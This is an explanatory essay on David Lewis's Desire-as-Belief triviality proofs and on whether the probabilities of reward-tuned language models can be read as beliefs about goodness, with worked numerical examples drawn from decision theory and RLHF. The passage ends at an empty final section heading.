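# Desire-as-belief triviality results and the reading of tuned language-model probabilities as credences about goodness

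## What would it mean for a model's probabilities to be beliefs about what is good?

Desire-as-Belief is a thesis in decision theory, the mathematical study of rational choice. It holds that a rational agent desires a thing exactly as strongly as it believes the thing to be good. In *Desire as belief* (1999), a reprint of a 1988 paper, the philosopher David Lewis formulated the thesis in order to refute it. He proved that it conflicts with the standard account of how rational agents revise their beliefs, except where an agent's beliefs are implausibly simple. Philosophers call this kind of proof a triviality result. Others have since generalised the proof, attacked its premises or proposed replacements for the thesis.

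Large language models give the thesis a new application. A language model assigns probabilities to possible continuations of a text. Developers first train it to predict human writing, and at that stage a high probability means, roughly, that a continuation is likely. They then train it further on rewards or on people's preferences, which shifts the probabilities towards responses that scored well. The probabilities then partly reflect what the trainers rewarded. Such a probability could be described as the model's belief that a response is good, its desire to give that response, or both. Decision theory defines belief and desire fairly exactly, so we can check these descriptions against its definitions.

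### Credence and desirability

A credence is a degree of belief, a number between 0 and 1 that measures how confident someone is that a proposition is true. The function C assigns these numbers to propositions. A proposition is anything that can be true or false, and we can picture it as the set of possibilities in which it is true. Credences must follow the rules of probability. In the version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology*, no credence is negative, the credences in all the separate possibilities sum to 1, and the credence in a proposition is the sum of the credences in the possibilities that make it true.

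A drum holds ten raffle tickets, of which one pays £100, three pay £20 and six pay nothing. Ada has drawn a ticket but not looked at it. Her credences in the three outcomes should be 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, so her credence that she has won something is 0.1 + 0.3 = 0.4. The organiser then tells her that her ticket is a winner. Under conditionalization, the standard rule for revising beliefs, she sets her credence in every possibility that the news rules out to zero, then multiplies the others by a common factor so that they again sum to 1. Her credence in winning nothing falls to zero, and 0.1 and 0.3 become 0.25 and 0.75. She still thinks £20 three times as likely as £100, as she did before the news. In symbols, on learning E the agent replaces each credence C(X) with C(X given E), which is C(X and E) divided by C(E).

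Richard Jeffrey, whose book *The Logic of Decision* supplied the framework for Lewis's argument, gave each proposition a second number, its desirability V. Another name for it is "news value", which Schwarz, in *A note on the scaling of desirability*, mentions and which is a helpful gloss: V(A) measures how good the news would be that A is true. Jeffrey's formula is

V(A) = Σ C(S given A) × V(A and S),

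where the sum runs over cases S that exclude one another and between them cover every way in which A could be true.

Suppose that Ada values each pound equally and that the organiser has not yet spoken. The desirability of her having a winning ticket is 0.25 × 100 + 0.75 × 20 = 40. The desirability of her having drawn a ticket at all is 0.1 × 100 + 0.3 × 20 + 0.6 × 0 = 16. Each figure is a weighted average of the values of the cases it covers, so the desirability of winning must lie between 20 and 100, whatever her credences are. If Ada came to suspect that a winning ticket was more likely to be the £100 one than a £20 one, the desirability of winning would rise, though money would be worth no more to her than before. If the organiser added ninety more blanks to the drum before the draw, her credence in winning would fall from 0.4 to 0.04, but the desirability of winning would stay at 40,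 because her credences affect it only through how they are divided among the winning cases.

Jeffrey's decision theory uses propositions as the objects of both belief and desire, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* explains. Earlier decision theory used states of the world for belief, and acts and outcomes for desire. For Jeffrey, even an act is a proposition that the agent has the power to make true. The same proposition A therefore has both a credence and a desirability, so we can ask whether the two are connected. Nothing in the theory makes the most desirable proposition the most probable one.

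Comparing the numbers also requires a common scale. Desirabilities have no natural zero or unit, but *Desire Beyond Belief* (Hájek and Pettit 2004) points out that they can be rescaled to run from 0 to 1 if they are bounded above and below. The simplest such scale assigns 1 to every situation in which things are good and 0 to every other situation. On that scale, V(A) is the credence that things are good given A, because the other situations add nothing to the average.

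Lewis wanted to equate desire for a proposition A with a belief about A itself. He paired each A with a goodness proposition, Å, which can be read as "A is good". Desire-as-Belief is then the claim that V(A) = C(Å) for every A and in every rational state of mind.

The equation is tied to an old dispute about what moves people to act. Humeans, named after David Hume, hold that belief never motivates action without an accompanying desire. As Lewis (1999) puts it in *Desire as belief II*, our actions "serve our values according to our credences". Anti-Humeans hold that a belief about what is right or good can motivate by itself or can produce the desire that does (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Moral Motivation*). If degrees of desire were simply degrees of belief in goodness, anti-Humeans would have an exact theory, and the separate desire that Humeans require would be unnecessary. Bradley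 and Stefánsson (2016), in *Desire, Expectation, and Invariance*, think Lewis overstated the link between the equation and anti-Humeanism, because a Humean can agree that rationality requires desires to match beliefs about the good and still deny that desires are such beliefs or are produced by them.

### Base and tuned distributions

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word) given the text so far. The probability of a whole response y is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. After the first stage of training, the model's probabilities over responses form the base distribution, p0. These are natural candidates for credences, since p0(y) is high when text like the prompt tends to continue with y.

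Developers need a reward for the next stage, a number r(y) that scores each response. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) describes reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which a separate model learns to predict which of two texts a person prefers and then supplies the score. For mathematics or code, a program can check the answer and return 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is wrong.

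Maximising reward and nothing else has an awkward consequence. If one response scores higher than every other, the best distribution puts all its probability on that response. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) notes that training of this sort can in practice leave much of a model's probability on single outputs. A common remedy is to maximise the average reward minus a penalty for leaving the base. The penalty is a constant β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average, over responses drawn from the new distribution, of the logarithm of new probability over old. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, gives the result for any positive β and any reward with an upper limit. Exactly one distribution does best:

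π(y) = p0(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z.

Here Z is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to 1. The formula multiplies each response's base probability by a factor that grows with its reward. A large β heavily penalizes departures from p0 and so keeps π close to it, while a small β lets the reward dominate.

This π is the ideal tuned distribution, and real models only approximate it. Some developers leave out the penalty. A network also cannot represent every distribution. Dymetman argues that when β is small and the reward is pass-or-fail, this limitation pushes training towards a handful of passing responses, far from the distribution the formula gives.

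To illustrate the formula, suppose someone asks a model how to get a wine stain out of a wool jumper, and the model has only three possible answers. Answer a is the most common but seldom works. Answer b is less common and works about half the time. Answer c is rare but nearly always works.

| Answer | Base probability | Chance of being good | Product | Tuned probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.12 | 0.333 |
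| b | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.15 | 0.417 |
| c | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.25 |

The last column assumes that the reward r for each answer is β times the natural logarithm of its chance of being good. Then exp(r/β) equals that chance, so each tuned probability is the product of the first two columns divided by the sum of those products, 0.36. From highest to lowest, the answers rank a, b, c by base probability; c, b, a by chance of being good; and b, a, c after tuning. Tuning puts b first although it is neither the most probable answer under the base model nor the most likely to be good, and c remains last because so little human writing recommends it.

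Because the choice of reward looks convenient, here is another way to reach the same numbers. Suppose each letter covers many wordings, a checker passes or fails each wording, and the chances in the table are the share of each letter's base probability that passes. Dymetman proves that as β shrinks towards zero, the ideal tuned distribution approaches the base distribution conditionalized on passing. Conditionalizing drops the probability of the failing wordings to zero and scales up the rest, as with Ada's ticket, so the totals for the three letters approach 0.333, 0.417 and 0.25.

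Suppose instead that the reward is an answer's chance of being good, so that the answers score 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9. With β at 1, the tuned probabilities are about 0.497, 0.336 and 0.167, which keeps the base model's order. With β at 0.1, they are about 0.005, 0.052 and 0.943, which reverses it. The judgement about which answers are good is the same in both cases, and the developers have changed only how strongly tuning penalizes departures from the base model. So anyone who takes π for a state of mind needs to explain what β corresponds to in that mind.

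### Three readings of the tuned numbers

Calling any of these numbers a belief or a desire assumes that a model can have such states. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *AI Wellbeing*, argue that most of the leading theories of mind allow beliefs and desires in language agents, which are programs that surround a language model with a memory and a planning routine. But their best candidate for an agent's belief is a sentence in its stored memory, which is very different from an output probability, so their argument lends little support to reading π as a credence. Lewis's theorem, however, doesn't require a theory of mind. It represents an agent only as a pair of functions, C and V, that obey certain rules. We can therefore ask whether π obeys the rules for C, V, or both without settling whether machines have minds.

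Let A be the proposition that the model gives a certain answer. The boldest proposal is that π(A) is both the credence in A and the desirability of A. The 0.417 for answer b would then be both the degree of confidence that b comes next and the measure of how good that would be. This has some appeal because reward has reshaped a number that began as a prediction. Korbak and colleagues describe the base distribution as a prior, the tuned one as a posterior, and the reward as the evidence that leads from one to the other. But they also see a tension between treating a language model as a generative model, which should capture the whole spread of plausible text, and treating it as a policy, the rule by which an agent acts, which should pick the best action. Training on reward alone treats it as a policy.

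Reward training often also includes a separate estimate of value. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a set-up in which the language model is the "actor", a probability distribution over tokens. The "critic", often an additional output on the same network, predicts how much reward to expect, less penalties, given the text so far. An expectation of value, given that certain things are the case, is very nearly what Jeffrey meant by desirability, so the critic is a more promising place to look for V than π.

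The goodness reading takes π(A) to be C(Å), the credence that A is good. This comes closest to the thesis that Lewis attacked, and anyone who adds that π(A) also measures how strongly the model favours A has in effect asserted Desire-as-Belief. But the reading fits the stain example badly. It would make 0.25 the credence that answer c is good, when the chance behind the reward was 0.9, and would make answer a look better than c. The tuned figure for c measures the probability that the answer is c given that it is good, not the probability that it is good given that it is c.

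*Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) observes that neither next-token training nor preference tuning requires a model's probability for an answer to match how often that answer is right. Developers can train for this match directly. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* discusses one method, in which the model writes a confidence figure next to its answer and a scoring rule rewards accurate confidence. Such a figure is much more plausibly a credence about goodness, at least in the thin sense of correctness, than the probability of the answer's own words.

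On the comparison reading, the change that reward makes in moving from p0 to π expresses desirability, and neither distribution does so alone. Tuning multiplies the probability of c by 2.5, that of b by about 1.39, and that of a by about 0.56. Ranking the options by these ratios gives c, b, a, which is their order of goodness and which neither distribution gives by itself. Engineers already use the logarithm of this ratio. *PoEM* (2026) blends several tuned models by adding weighted log-ratios, token by token, to the log-probabilities of the model they started from. On this reading, p0 can still be a credence.

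## Can one function be both a probability and a desirability?

The boldest proposal was that π(A) is both the credence that the model will give answer A and the desirability of its giving that answer. We can test this before anyone learns anything, by joining two propositions with "or".

In the stain example, the tuned probabilities of answers a and b are 0.333 and 0.417. The model cannot give both answers, so the probability that it gives one or the other is their sum, 0.75. If the same figures are desirabilities, b is the better answer. The news that the model gave a or b cannot be better than the news that it gave b, so the desirability of "a or b" is at most 0.417 and cannot equal its probability.

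The lecture notes *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* illustrate the mismatch with a picnic that you would be equally happy to have in Alder Park or Buckeye Park. If desirabilities added up as probabilities do, learning that the picnic will be in one of the two parks would please you twice as much as learning that it will be in Alder Park, which is clearly wrong. Anything that is bound to be true also has the highest possible probability. It doesn't have the highest possible desirability, since there are things you want more than for it to either rain or not rain tomorrow.

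### Adding and averaging

The argument doesn't depend on the example. Let A and B exclude each other, and let both have positive credence. Then C(A or B) = C(A) + C(B), which is greater than either credence alone. Jeffrey's formula, applied to the same two cases, gives

V(A or B) = [C(A) × V(A) + C(B) × V(B)] / [C(A) + C(B)].

This is a weighted average, so it cannot exceed the larger of V(A) and V(B). But if an agent leaves open two exclusive possibilities, A and B, then C(A or B) must exceed the larger of C(A) and C(B), so V and C cannot be the same function for that agent. Rejecting the averaging rule would avoid this result but would be hard to justify, because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, the rule requires only that no proposition be better, or worse, than every way in which it could come true.

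Desirability cannot be a strictly rising or strictly falling function of probability, so it is not probability on another scale in the way that Fahrenheit is Celsius on another scale. Suppose that V(A) = f(C(A)). If f always rises as credence rises, "A or B" would be more desirable than both A and B, because it is more probable than either. If f always falls, "A or B" would be less desirable than both, and averaging excludes both cases.

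Functions that rise in some places and fall in others are harder to exclude, and one may exist when there are few possibilities. Ada's credences in winning £100, £20 and nothing were 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. Every combination of these outcomes has a different credence, so we could define a function by listing the desirability that goes with each credence: 100 for 0.1, 20 for 0.3, 40 for 0.4, 0 for 0.6, and so on. But once we include the toss of a fair coin, credence no longer determines desirability. "Ada's ticket is a blank and the coin lands heads" has a credence of 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 and a desirability of 0, but "Ada's ticket is worth £20" has the same credence and a desirability of 20.

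With enough coins, the same thing happens to every non-constant function. Call a collection of propositions finely divisible if, for any positive p and q that sum to 1 or less, it contains mutually exclusive propositions with credences p and q. Suppose that V(A) = f(C(A)) for every A with positive credence, and that f is bounded, so that its values all lie between −M and M for some number M.

Multiplying the averaging formula through by C(A) + C(B) gives

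(p + q) × f(p + q) = p × f(p) + q × f(q).

Credence times desirability is additive, although desirability alone is not. Bolker's *An Existence Theorem for The Logic of Decision* in effect works in the other direction, starting with an additive quantity called "value" and dividing it by probability to get desirability. If g(p) stands for p × f(p), then g(p + q) = g(p) + g(q).

Certainty can be divided into n equally probable parts. Because g is additive, each part has g(1/n) = g(1)/n, and m parts together have g(m/n) = (m/n) × g(1). Dividing both sides by m/n gives f(m/n) = g(1) = f(1). Every proposition whose credence is a positive rational number therefore has the same desirability.

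For any other credence p, we can choose a fraction r slightly below it. Then g(p) = g(r) + g(p − r), and the last term has size at most M × (p − r), which we can make as small as we like by moving r closer to p. So g(p) = p × g(1), and therefore f(p) = f(1) here too. This means that f is constant and the agent is indifferent to everything.

A model with a limited vocabulary and a maximum response length can produce only finitely many responses, so this last proof does not apply to the responses alone, but it does apply once we include enough independent coin tosses. The earlier proofs need only two possible responses.

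The results so far are elementary consequences of Jeffrey's axioms, not Lewis's theorem. They involve no change of mind, and they compare the desirability of A with the credence in A itself, whereas Desire-as-Belief compares it with the credence in a different proposition, Å. No law of probability makes the credence that "A or B" is good equal to the sum of the credences that A is good and that B is good, so these results do not refute Desire-as-Belief.

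A cleverer defence of the boldest proposal starts from the fact that an agent's preferences do not settle which function is C and which is V. The Stanford Encyclopedia notes that two pairs of functions can represent the same preferences even if they differ on which of two propositions is more probable. The blog post *probability is real and value is complex* draws each proposition as an arrow with horizontal length equal to its probability and vertical length equal to its probability times its desirability. Within limits, rotating all the arrows together changes the probabilities and desirabilities but not the preferences. In the post's example, a traveller must go left or right without knowing which of two equally likely worlds is actual. After a rotation of 30 degrees, going left has become evidence about which world is actual, but it is still the better choice.

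So the line between belief and desire depends partly on how we choose to represent the agent. But π still can't be both functions in any rotated pair unless the agent is certain of everything, because the first function adds across incompatible propositions and the second averages.

### Counting the good responses

The goodness reading takes π(A) to be the credence that A is good. It has a different problem, which comes from counting and does not depend on any theory of desire.

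If each possible response scores 1 when it is good and 0 when it is not, a response's expected score is the credence that it is good. The expected number of good responses is the sum of these credences, even if one response's being good makes another's more likely. The tuned probabilities sum to 1, so reading them as credences in goodness implies that the expected number of good responses is exactly 1 for every prompt, whether the user wants the boiling point of water or a limerick.

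In the stain example, the three answers had chances of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9 of being good. These chances sum to 1.6, which is the expected number of good answers. The tuned probabilities must sum to 1 because they form a distribution over the three answers, so they fall short by 0.6. A different reward or β would change how this shortfall is divided among the answers, but not its size.

The reading makes sense where exactly one response can be good, as in a multiple-choice test with one correct letter. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) point out in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* that a base model's probabilities for the letters are often calibrated on such tests, so answers given a probability of 70% are right about 70% of the time.

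Outside such tests, even a question with a single correct answer usually has many correct responses. Asked for the capital of France, a model might reply "Paris" or "It's Paris". Suppose it gives each of these a probability of 0.45 and gives "Lyon" 0.1. Both correct wordings are good if Paris is the capital and bad if it isn't, so if the model's credence that Paris is the capital is 0.9, its credence that each wording is good should also be 0.9. The goodness reading puts each at 0.45. If ten equally likely wordings share the 0.9, each gets 0.09, which is lower than the probability of "Lyon".

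Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021), in *Surface Form Competition*, described different wordings of the same answer competing for probability in GPT-3. Asked for the most populous nation in North America, the model gave "USA" a higher probability than "Canada". When they replaced "USA" with "U.S. of A.", "Canada" had the higher probability. *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) measures the probability lost to other wordings as the total probability of all the synonyms minus the probability of the listed wording. For "Paris", this loss is 0.45 with two wordings and 0.81 with ten.

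An obvious repair is to add up the probabilities of different wordings of the same answer. Nakkiran and colleagues sampled 50 responses to each question, grouped them by meaning, and took the largest group's share as the model's confidence. They ran more than 650 such evaluations on models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Base models that answered straight away, in a phrase or a sentence, were nearly always well calibrated. Models with further training were often poorly calibrated, and typically overconfident. In one family, the version trained by direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected responses, was much worse calibrated than its two predecessors. So the repair works best for the base model, p0, but the goodness reading is about the tuned model, π.

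Developers can try to restore calibration through further training. *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) combines a reward for correct answers with a second reward that encourages sampled answers to agree when they are correct and not when they are wrong. This is promising for questions with one right answer. For the wine stain, agreement would be an odd measure of confidence, because answers b and c could both work despite disagreeing. Grouping answers by meaning doesn't help either, since the three answers mean different things and their chances of being good still sum to 1.6.

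### Keeping only the order, or only single responses

A defender of either reading could give up the exact figures and keep the order, so that a more probable response is at least a better one. For the boldest proposal this fails as soon as "or" comes in, as the argument about strictly rising functions showed. For single responses, the formula for the ideal tuned distribution tells us exactly when the order is right. Response x is more probable than response y when

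r(x) − r(y) > β × ln(p0(y)/p0(x)).

A better response outranks a more common one only if its advantage in reward outweighs its rarity. When the reward in the stain example is an answer's chance of being good, the tuned order matches the order of goodness only if β is below about 0.36. When the reward is pass or fail, all passing responses get the same reward, so their order depends only on the base model. "United States" would then count as a better answer than "U.S. of A." because more people write it.

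Real models have done worse than the formula. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced DPO, which raises the probability of preferred responses relative to rejected ones, but a preferred response can still end up less probable than the rejected one. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) found that most leading preference-tuned models of the time gave the preferred response the higher probability in fewer than 60% of pairs, where guessing would give 50%. It attributes much of this to DPO, which is poor at correcting even mild ranking errors in the model it starts from.

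Even a perfect ranking by chance of being good would not be a ranking by desirability, which also depends on how good or bad the possible outcomes are. Russell and Hawthorne (2015), in *General Dynamic Triviality Theorems*, imagine a box that is probably good to receive but might contain a deadly python. Answer c could be similar if it rarely fails but dissolves the jumper when it does.

The other retreat is to apply the boldest proposal only to single complete responses, not to combinations of them. This is consistent. Jeffrey's axioms allow any desirabilities for the smallest possibilities, so we may set V equal to the probabilities of a, b and c, which are 0.333, 0.417 and 0.25. The desirability of a combination is then the average of its members' desirabilities, weighted by probability. The desirability of "a or b" is 0.38, but its probability is 0.75. The desirability of "a, b or c"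 is about 0.35, but its probability is 1. V matches probability for the three single responses but for none of the other four propositions with positive probability.

But combinations are hard to avoid in a language model, because it generates text one token at a time. The probability that a reply begins with "Use" is the sum of the probabilities of all the complete replies that begin that way. Except for those that finish a reply, the probabilities the network computes each cover many possible replies, so the restriction excludes them. In contrast, the reward that an accurate critic predicts after "Use" is an average over the possible continuations, as a desirability should be.

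A complete response is also probably not one of the smallest possibilities. To separate an agent's desires from the effect of its beliefs, Schwarz suggests looking at maximally specific propositions, which leave nothing open. "The model gives answer c" leaves open whether the stain comes out. It covers both the case where c works and the case where it doesn't, so its probability is the sum of their probabilities, while its desirability is the average of their desirabilities. A defender would have to explain why the identity holds for whole responses but not for the more specific cases they cover.

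The restriction does not help the goodness reading, which already had trouble with single responses. If we weaken the reading in both ways and compare only the order of single responses, a modest claim still holds for an ideally tuned model. If two responses were equally probable before tuning, the one that is more probable afterwards has the higher reward. But to apply even this claim, we need the responses' probabilities under p0, which we can't get from π alone.

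## What did Lewis prove against identifying desire with belief?

The arguments about adding and averaging do not refute Desire-as-Belief, because V(A) and C(Å) can be equal at any one moment. Lewis objects that they cannot stay equal as the agent learns.

Lewis imagines that your philosophy department is choosing between two candidates. Neiss is your old friend and would be a pleasant colleague. Meane would be an unpleasant one but is slightly better at philosophy, and you vote for Meane because you believe that would be good, all things considered. An anti-Humean concludes that a belief has moved you against your desires. Lewis replies that you also desire to hire the best candidate, though this desire is "cold" and unenthusiastic. But the anti-Humean can accept the cold desire and say that it is just your belief that hiring Meane would be good, an answer that Desire-as-Belief makes exact.

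### One goodness proposition for each A

Hájek and Pettit state the thesis in full: for every proposition A there is a proposition Å such that, for every rational pair of functions C and V, V(A) = C(Å). Because "there is a proposition Å" comes before "for every rational pair", the same Å must satisfy the equation for every rational agent and after every rational change of mind.

If we could choose a different Å for each state of mind, the equation would place almost no constraint on the agent's desires. Suppose that V(A) is 0.4 and that the agent's credence in rain tomorrow is also 0.4. "It will rain tomorrow" could then serve as Å until a new forecast changed that credence, but it is not the proposition that A is good. A more principled version lets the meaning of "good" vary with the agent's state of mind. It is a serious reply to Lewis, but it is a different thesis from the one he refuted.

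The simple version of the thesis also treats goodness as all or nothing, so only the agent's confidence comes in degrees. Confidence that something is good is different from how good it is. Christian Piller, in *Doing What Is Best*, illustrates the difference by comparing being certain that a phone works half the time with thinking there is an even chance that it works perfectly. Lewis extended his proof to degrees of goodness, so we can follow the simpler all-or-nothing version here.

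### The 1988 proof

Experience sometimes changes our confidence without making us certain of anything. A glimpse of a cloth by candlelight might raise your credence that it is green from 0.3 to 0.7. Ordinary conditionalization doesn't cover this, because it applies only when the agent becomes certain of the evidence. Richard Jeffrey proposed a more general rule, now called Jeffrey conditionalization. If experience changes the agent's credence in E, the new credence in any proposition X is

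C_new(X) = C(X given E) × C_new(E) + C(X given not-E) × C_new(not-E).

The agent keeps the old credences conditional on E and on not-E, and changes only the weight each gets. Ordinary conditionalization is the special case in which C_new(E) is 1. Lewis's first proof, as Byrne and Hájek note in *David Hume, David Lewis, and decision theory*, assumes that reweighting credences in this way is rationally permissible.

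Lewis's own example, which Piller quotes, comes from *The Pirates of Penzance*. Frederic knows that Stanley has often escaped the pirates' anger by claiming to be an orphan, and now discovers that Stanley isn't one. He expects the pirates to find out too, so he becomes more confident that they will be angry. He also thinks Stanley would deserve their anger, so his desire for them to be angry grows stronger. The discovery raises both his credence in A, that the pirates will be angry, and his desire for A. Desire-as-Belief rules this out, even though it seems ordinary.

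To see why, suppose, using invented numbers, that Frederic's credence that the pirates will be angry is 0.8 if Stanley is not an orphan and 0.2 if he is. The desirability of their anger is 0.9 if Stanley is not an orphan and 0.1 if he is. When Frederic is certain that Stanley is not an orphan, V(A) is 0.9, so Desire-as-Belief requires C(Å) to be 0.9 as well. When he is certain that Stanley is an orphan, V(A) is 0.1, so C(Å) must be 0.1 too.

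Now suppose Frederic thinks Stanley is as likely to be an orphan as not. Jeffrey's rule puts C(Å) halfway between 0.9 and 0.1, at 0.5. Desirability, however, uses credences given A, and the pirates' anger would raise Frederic's credence that Stanley is no orphan to 0.8, because it is evidence for it. So V(A) = 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74. The equation therefore fails when Frederic is in doubt, although it holds when he is certain either way.

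The same problem arises with other numbers. Let x be Frederic's credence that Stanley is no orphan. C(Å) and C(A) are both linear functions of x, and V(A) is a linear function of x divided by C(A). If V(A) = C(Å) for every x, then C(Å) × C(A) must equal the linear function in the numerator. The product of two non-constant linear functions contains an x² term, so at least one of C(Å) and C(A) must be constant. Desire-as-Belief therefore implies that no evidence can change both how likely an agent thinks A is and how much the agent wants it.

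### The 1996 proof

Lewis later called this proof "needlessly complicated" and offered another that uses only ordinary conditionalization. Let A be the proposition that the council will build a new bridge, and Å the proposition that it would be good if the council did. Suppose an agent who satisfies Desire-as-Belief learns that A is true.

1. Before the news, V(A) = C(Å), by Desire-as-Belief.
2. After the news, the agent's credence in Å is C(Å given A), by conditionalization.
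3. The agent is still rational, so Desire-as-Belief still applies, and the new V(A) equals C(Å given A).
4. The new V(A) equals the old V(A), by Invariance.
5. Therefore C(Å given A) = C(Å).

Invariance, in line 4, is the premise that learning A leaves the desirability of A unchanged. Williams (2010), in *Counterfactual desire as belief*, derives it from Jeffrey's formula. V(A) is an average over the ways A could be true, weighted by the agent's credences given A. Learning A turns those conditional credences into the agent's actual credences, and conditioning on A again changes nothing. So if the agent's values for fully specified situations stay the same, the average does too. In the raffle example, the desirability of Ada's having a winning ticket was 40 before the organiser spoke, and once she knew she had one it was still 0.25 × 100 + 0.75 × 20 = 40. Critics of Lewis have questioned whether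 this is the right way to measure the desirability of something already known, and much of the later debate concerns that question.

Line 5 is Independence, which in Piller's words means that nothing can be evidence for its own goodness. He argues that this is implausible. Suppose John comes to parties only when he is in a good mood, and parties succeed when he is in a good mood. Then his coming is evidence that his coming is good. Piller also uses Huw Price's example of a nephew who cares only about money. The nephew will inherit a fortune from his Aunt Agatha if she dies in a healthy economy and nothing if she dies in a recession. She will try to stay alive through a recession, so her death would be evidence that the economy is healthy and therefore, by his standards, that her death is good.

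A defender of the thesis could accept Independence as a demand of reason, arguing that we should judge whether a bridge would be good on its merits, not by whether the council will build it. Lewis replies that even if an agent's credences satisfy Independence today, a piece of news can make them violate it.

Suppose the agent's credence in A is 0.5 and in Å is 0.4, and that the two are independent. The credence in each combination is the product of the credences in its parts, as in the "Before" column below. A friend who knows both the council's plans and the merits of the bridge says only that either the council will build the bridge or it would be good if the council did, so the agent learns "A or Å".

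| | Before | After learning "A or Å" | After learning "not both A and Å" |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and Å | 0.2 | 0.286 | 0 |
| A but not Å | 0.3 | 0.429 | 0.375 |
| Å but not A | 0.2 | 0.286 | 0.25 |
| Neither | 0.3 | 0 | 0.375 |
| C(Å) | 0.4 | 0.571 | 0.25 |
| C(Å given A) | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 |

The news removes the 0.3 that was on "neither" and divides each of the other credences by 0.7. This raises C(Å) from 0.4 to about 0.571. But C(Å given A) depends only on how credence is divided among the cases in which A is true, and the news rules out none of those, so it remains 0.4. Campbell (2017), in *Against Lewis on ‘Desire as Belief’*, sets this step out as a chain, in which C′ stands for the credences after the news:

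C′(Å given A) = C(Å given A) = C(Å) < C′(Å).

The agent began with rational credences, revised them by the standard rule, and then violated Independence. Desire-as-Belief and Invariance together require Independence in every rational state, so the premises contradict each other.

The equation itself also fails. V(A) stays the same, as C(Å given A) does, because it depends only on credences given A, and the news has not changed those. The agent therefore still desires the bridge to degree 0.4 but now believes to degree 0.571 that it would be good.

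"A or Å" is an odd thing to be told, but other news has a similar effect. Bradley and List's *Desire-as-belief revisited* (2009) uses the proposition that A and Å are not both true. Our agent might learn this from a friend who knows that the council never builds anything worth building. C(Å given A) then falls to 0, but C(Å) is still 0.25, as the last column of the table shows.

### Trivial cases and looser versions

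Lewis concluded that, except in trivial cases, the thesis "collapses into contradiction". As Williams observes, the argument requires positive credence in all four combinations of A and Å. When Independence holds, this just means that the agent is uncertain about both A and Å. An agent who is certain that the council will build the bridge learns nothing from "A or Å". If the agent is certain that the bridge would be good, or certain that it would not be, no evidence can change C(Å), so C(Å) and C(Å given A) cannot differ.

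The thesis survives only in trivial cases, where for every A the agent is certain either whether A is true or whether A is good. Williams thinks that restricting the thesis to such agents amounts to giving it up. That seems right, because we are often unsure both whether something will happen and whether it would be good.

The bridge example also rules out a looser version of Desire-as-Belief, on which desire is only proportional to belief in goodness, so that V(A) = k × C(Å) for some fixed positive k. In the example, V(A) stays the same while C(Å) rises by almost half, which no fixed k allows. For the same reason, dropping the exact numbers and keeping only the order doesn't help, because the example rules out any fixed rule on which a stronger belief in Å always goes with a stronger desire for A.

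Hájek and Pettit object to weakening the thesis so that desire and belief need only be close, because the gaps between them can be dramatic and can go in either direction. Suppose an agent has a credence of 0.001 in A and an independent credence of 0.05 in Å. Learning "A or Å" raises C(Å) to about 0.98, because Å was much more likely than A. The news leaves V(A) unchanged, so V(A) must differ from C(Å) by more than 0.46 either before or after the news. A thesis loose enough to allow that would permit the same moderate desire for a thing whether the agent thinks it almost certainly good or almost certainly not good.

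### Opinionation or indifference

The conflict also arises when belief and desire are not measured on a scale from 0 to 1. This matters because few people have a credence of exactly 0.4 in anything. Collins's *Belief, Desire, and Revision* (1988), from the same year as Lewis's first proof, studied belief and desire together with the revision of belief. Bradley and Stefánsson describe the result as a conflict between a qualitative version of Desire-as-Belief and plausible constraints on how beliefs should change. On a qualitative approach, an agent accepts a proposition, rejects it or suspends judgement, without assigning it a degree.

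Arló Costa, Collins and Levi (1995) state their result in their title, *Desire-as-belief implies opinionation or indifference*. An opinionated agent is certain whether each proposition is true or false. An indifferent agent finds everything that could happen equally desirable. Opinionated agents pose no problem for Desire-as-Belief because they have no open questions for evidence to bear on. According to Bradley and Stefánsson, this proof relies on Invariance, as Lewis's proofs do.

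The bridge argument already comes close to proving such a result. Ada thinks she might win £100, £20 or nothing, and her desirabilities are on a scale from 0 to 1. Since she is uncertain whether each outcome will happen, she must be certain whether each is good to avoid the earlier contradiction. Desire-as-Belief then gives each outcome a desirability of exactly 0 or 1. The same is true of "£100 or £20", about which she is also uncertain. But the desirability of "£100 or £20" is a weighted average of the desirabilities of its two parts, with some weight on each. If one part had desirability 0 and the other 1, the average would be neither 0 nor 1, so the two prizes must be equally desirable. The same argument applies to each prize paired with winning nothing, so Ada must be indifferent between all three outcomes.

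The argument applies to anyone who leaves open at least three mutually exclusive possibilities. An agent who leaves open only two, one wholly good and the other wholly bad, can satisfy Desire-as-Belief without being opinionated or indifferent, but nobody's beliefs are that simple.

### Whatever is not good must be the case

Russell and Hawthorne found a shorter route to an absurd conclusion. Let B be any proposition at all. Learning "A or B" cannot change V(A), because it rules out none of the ways in which A could be true. Applying Desire-as-Belief before and after the news gives

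C(Å given A or B) = C(Å).

So Å is independent of "A or B" for any B. The Independence condition from Lewis's proof is the special case where B is A.

Independence is symmetric. If "A or B" is no evidence for Å, then Å is no evidence for "A or B", so C(A or B given Å) = C(A or B). When B is Å, "A or B" is certain given Å, so C(A or Å) must be 1. The agent must then have zero credence that A is neither true nor good, but that credence was 0.3 in the bridge example.

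Russell and Hawthorne use the name "Pessimistic Conclusion" for the result that whatever is not good must be the case. It holds whenever A and Å both have positive credence. Someone who is 90% confident that hail on her wedding day would not be good must be at least 90% confident that it will hail. Lewis had drawn other absurd consequences from the thesis, but Russell and Hawthorne consider this one bad enough on its own.

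### Order and repetition

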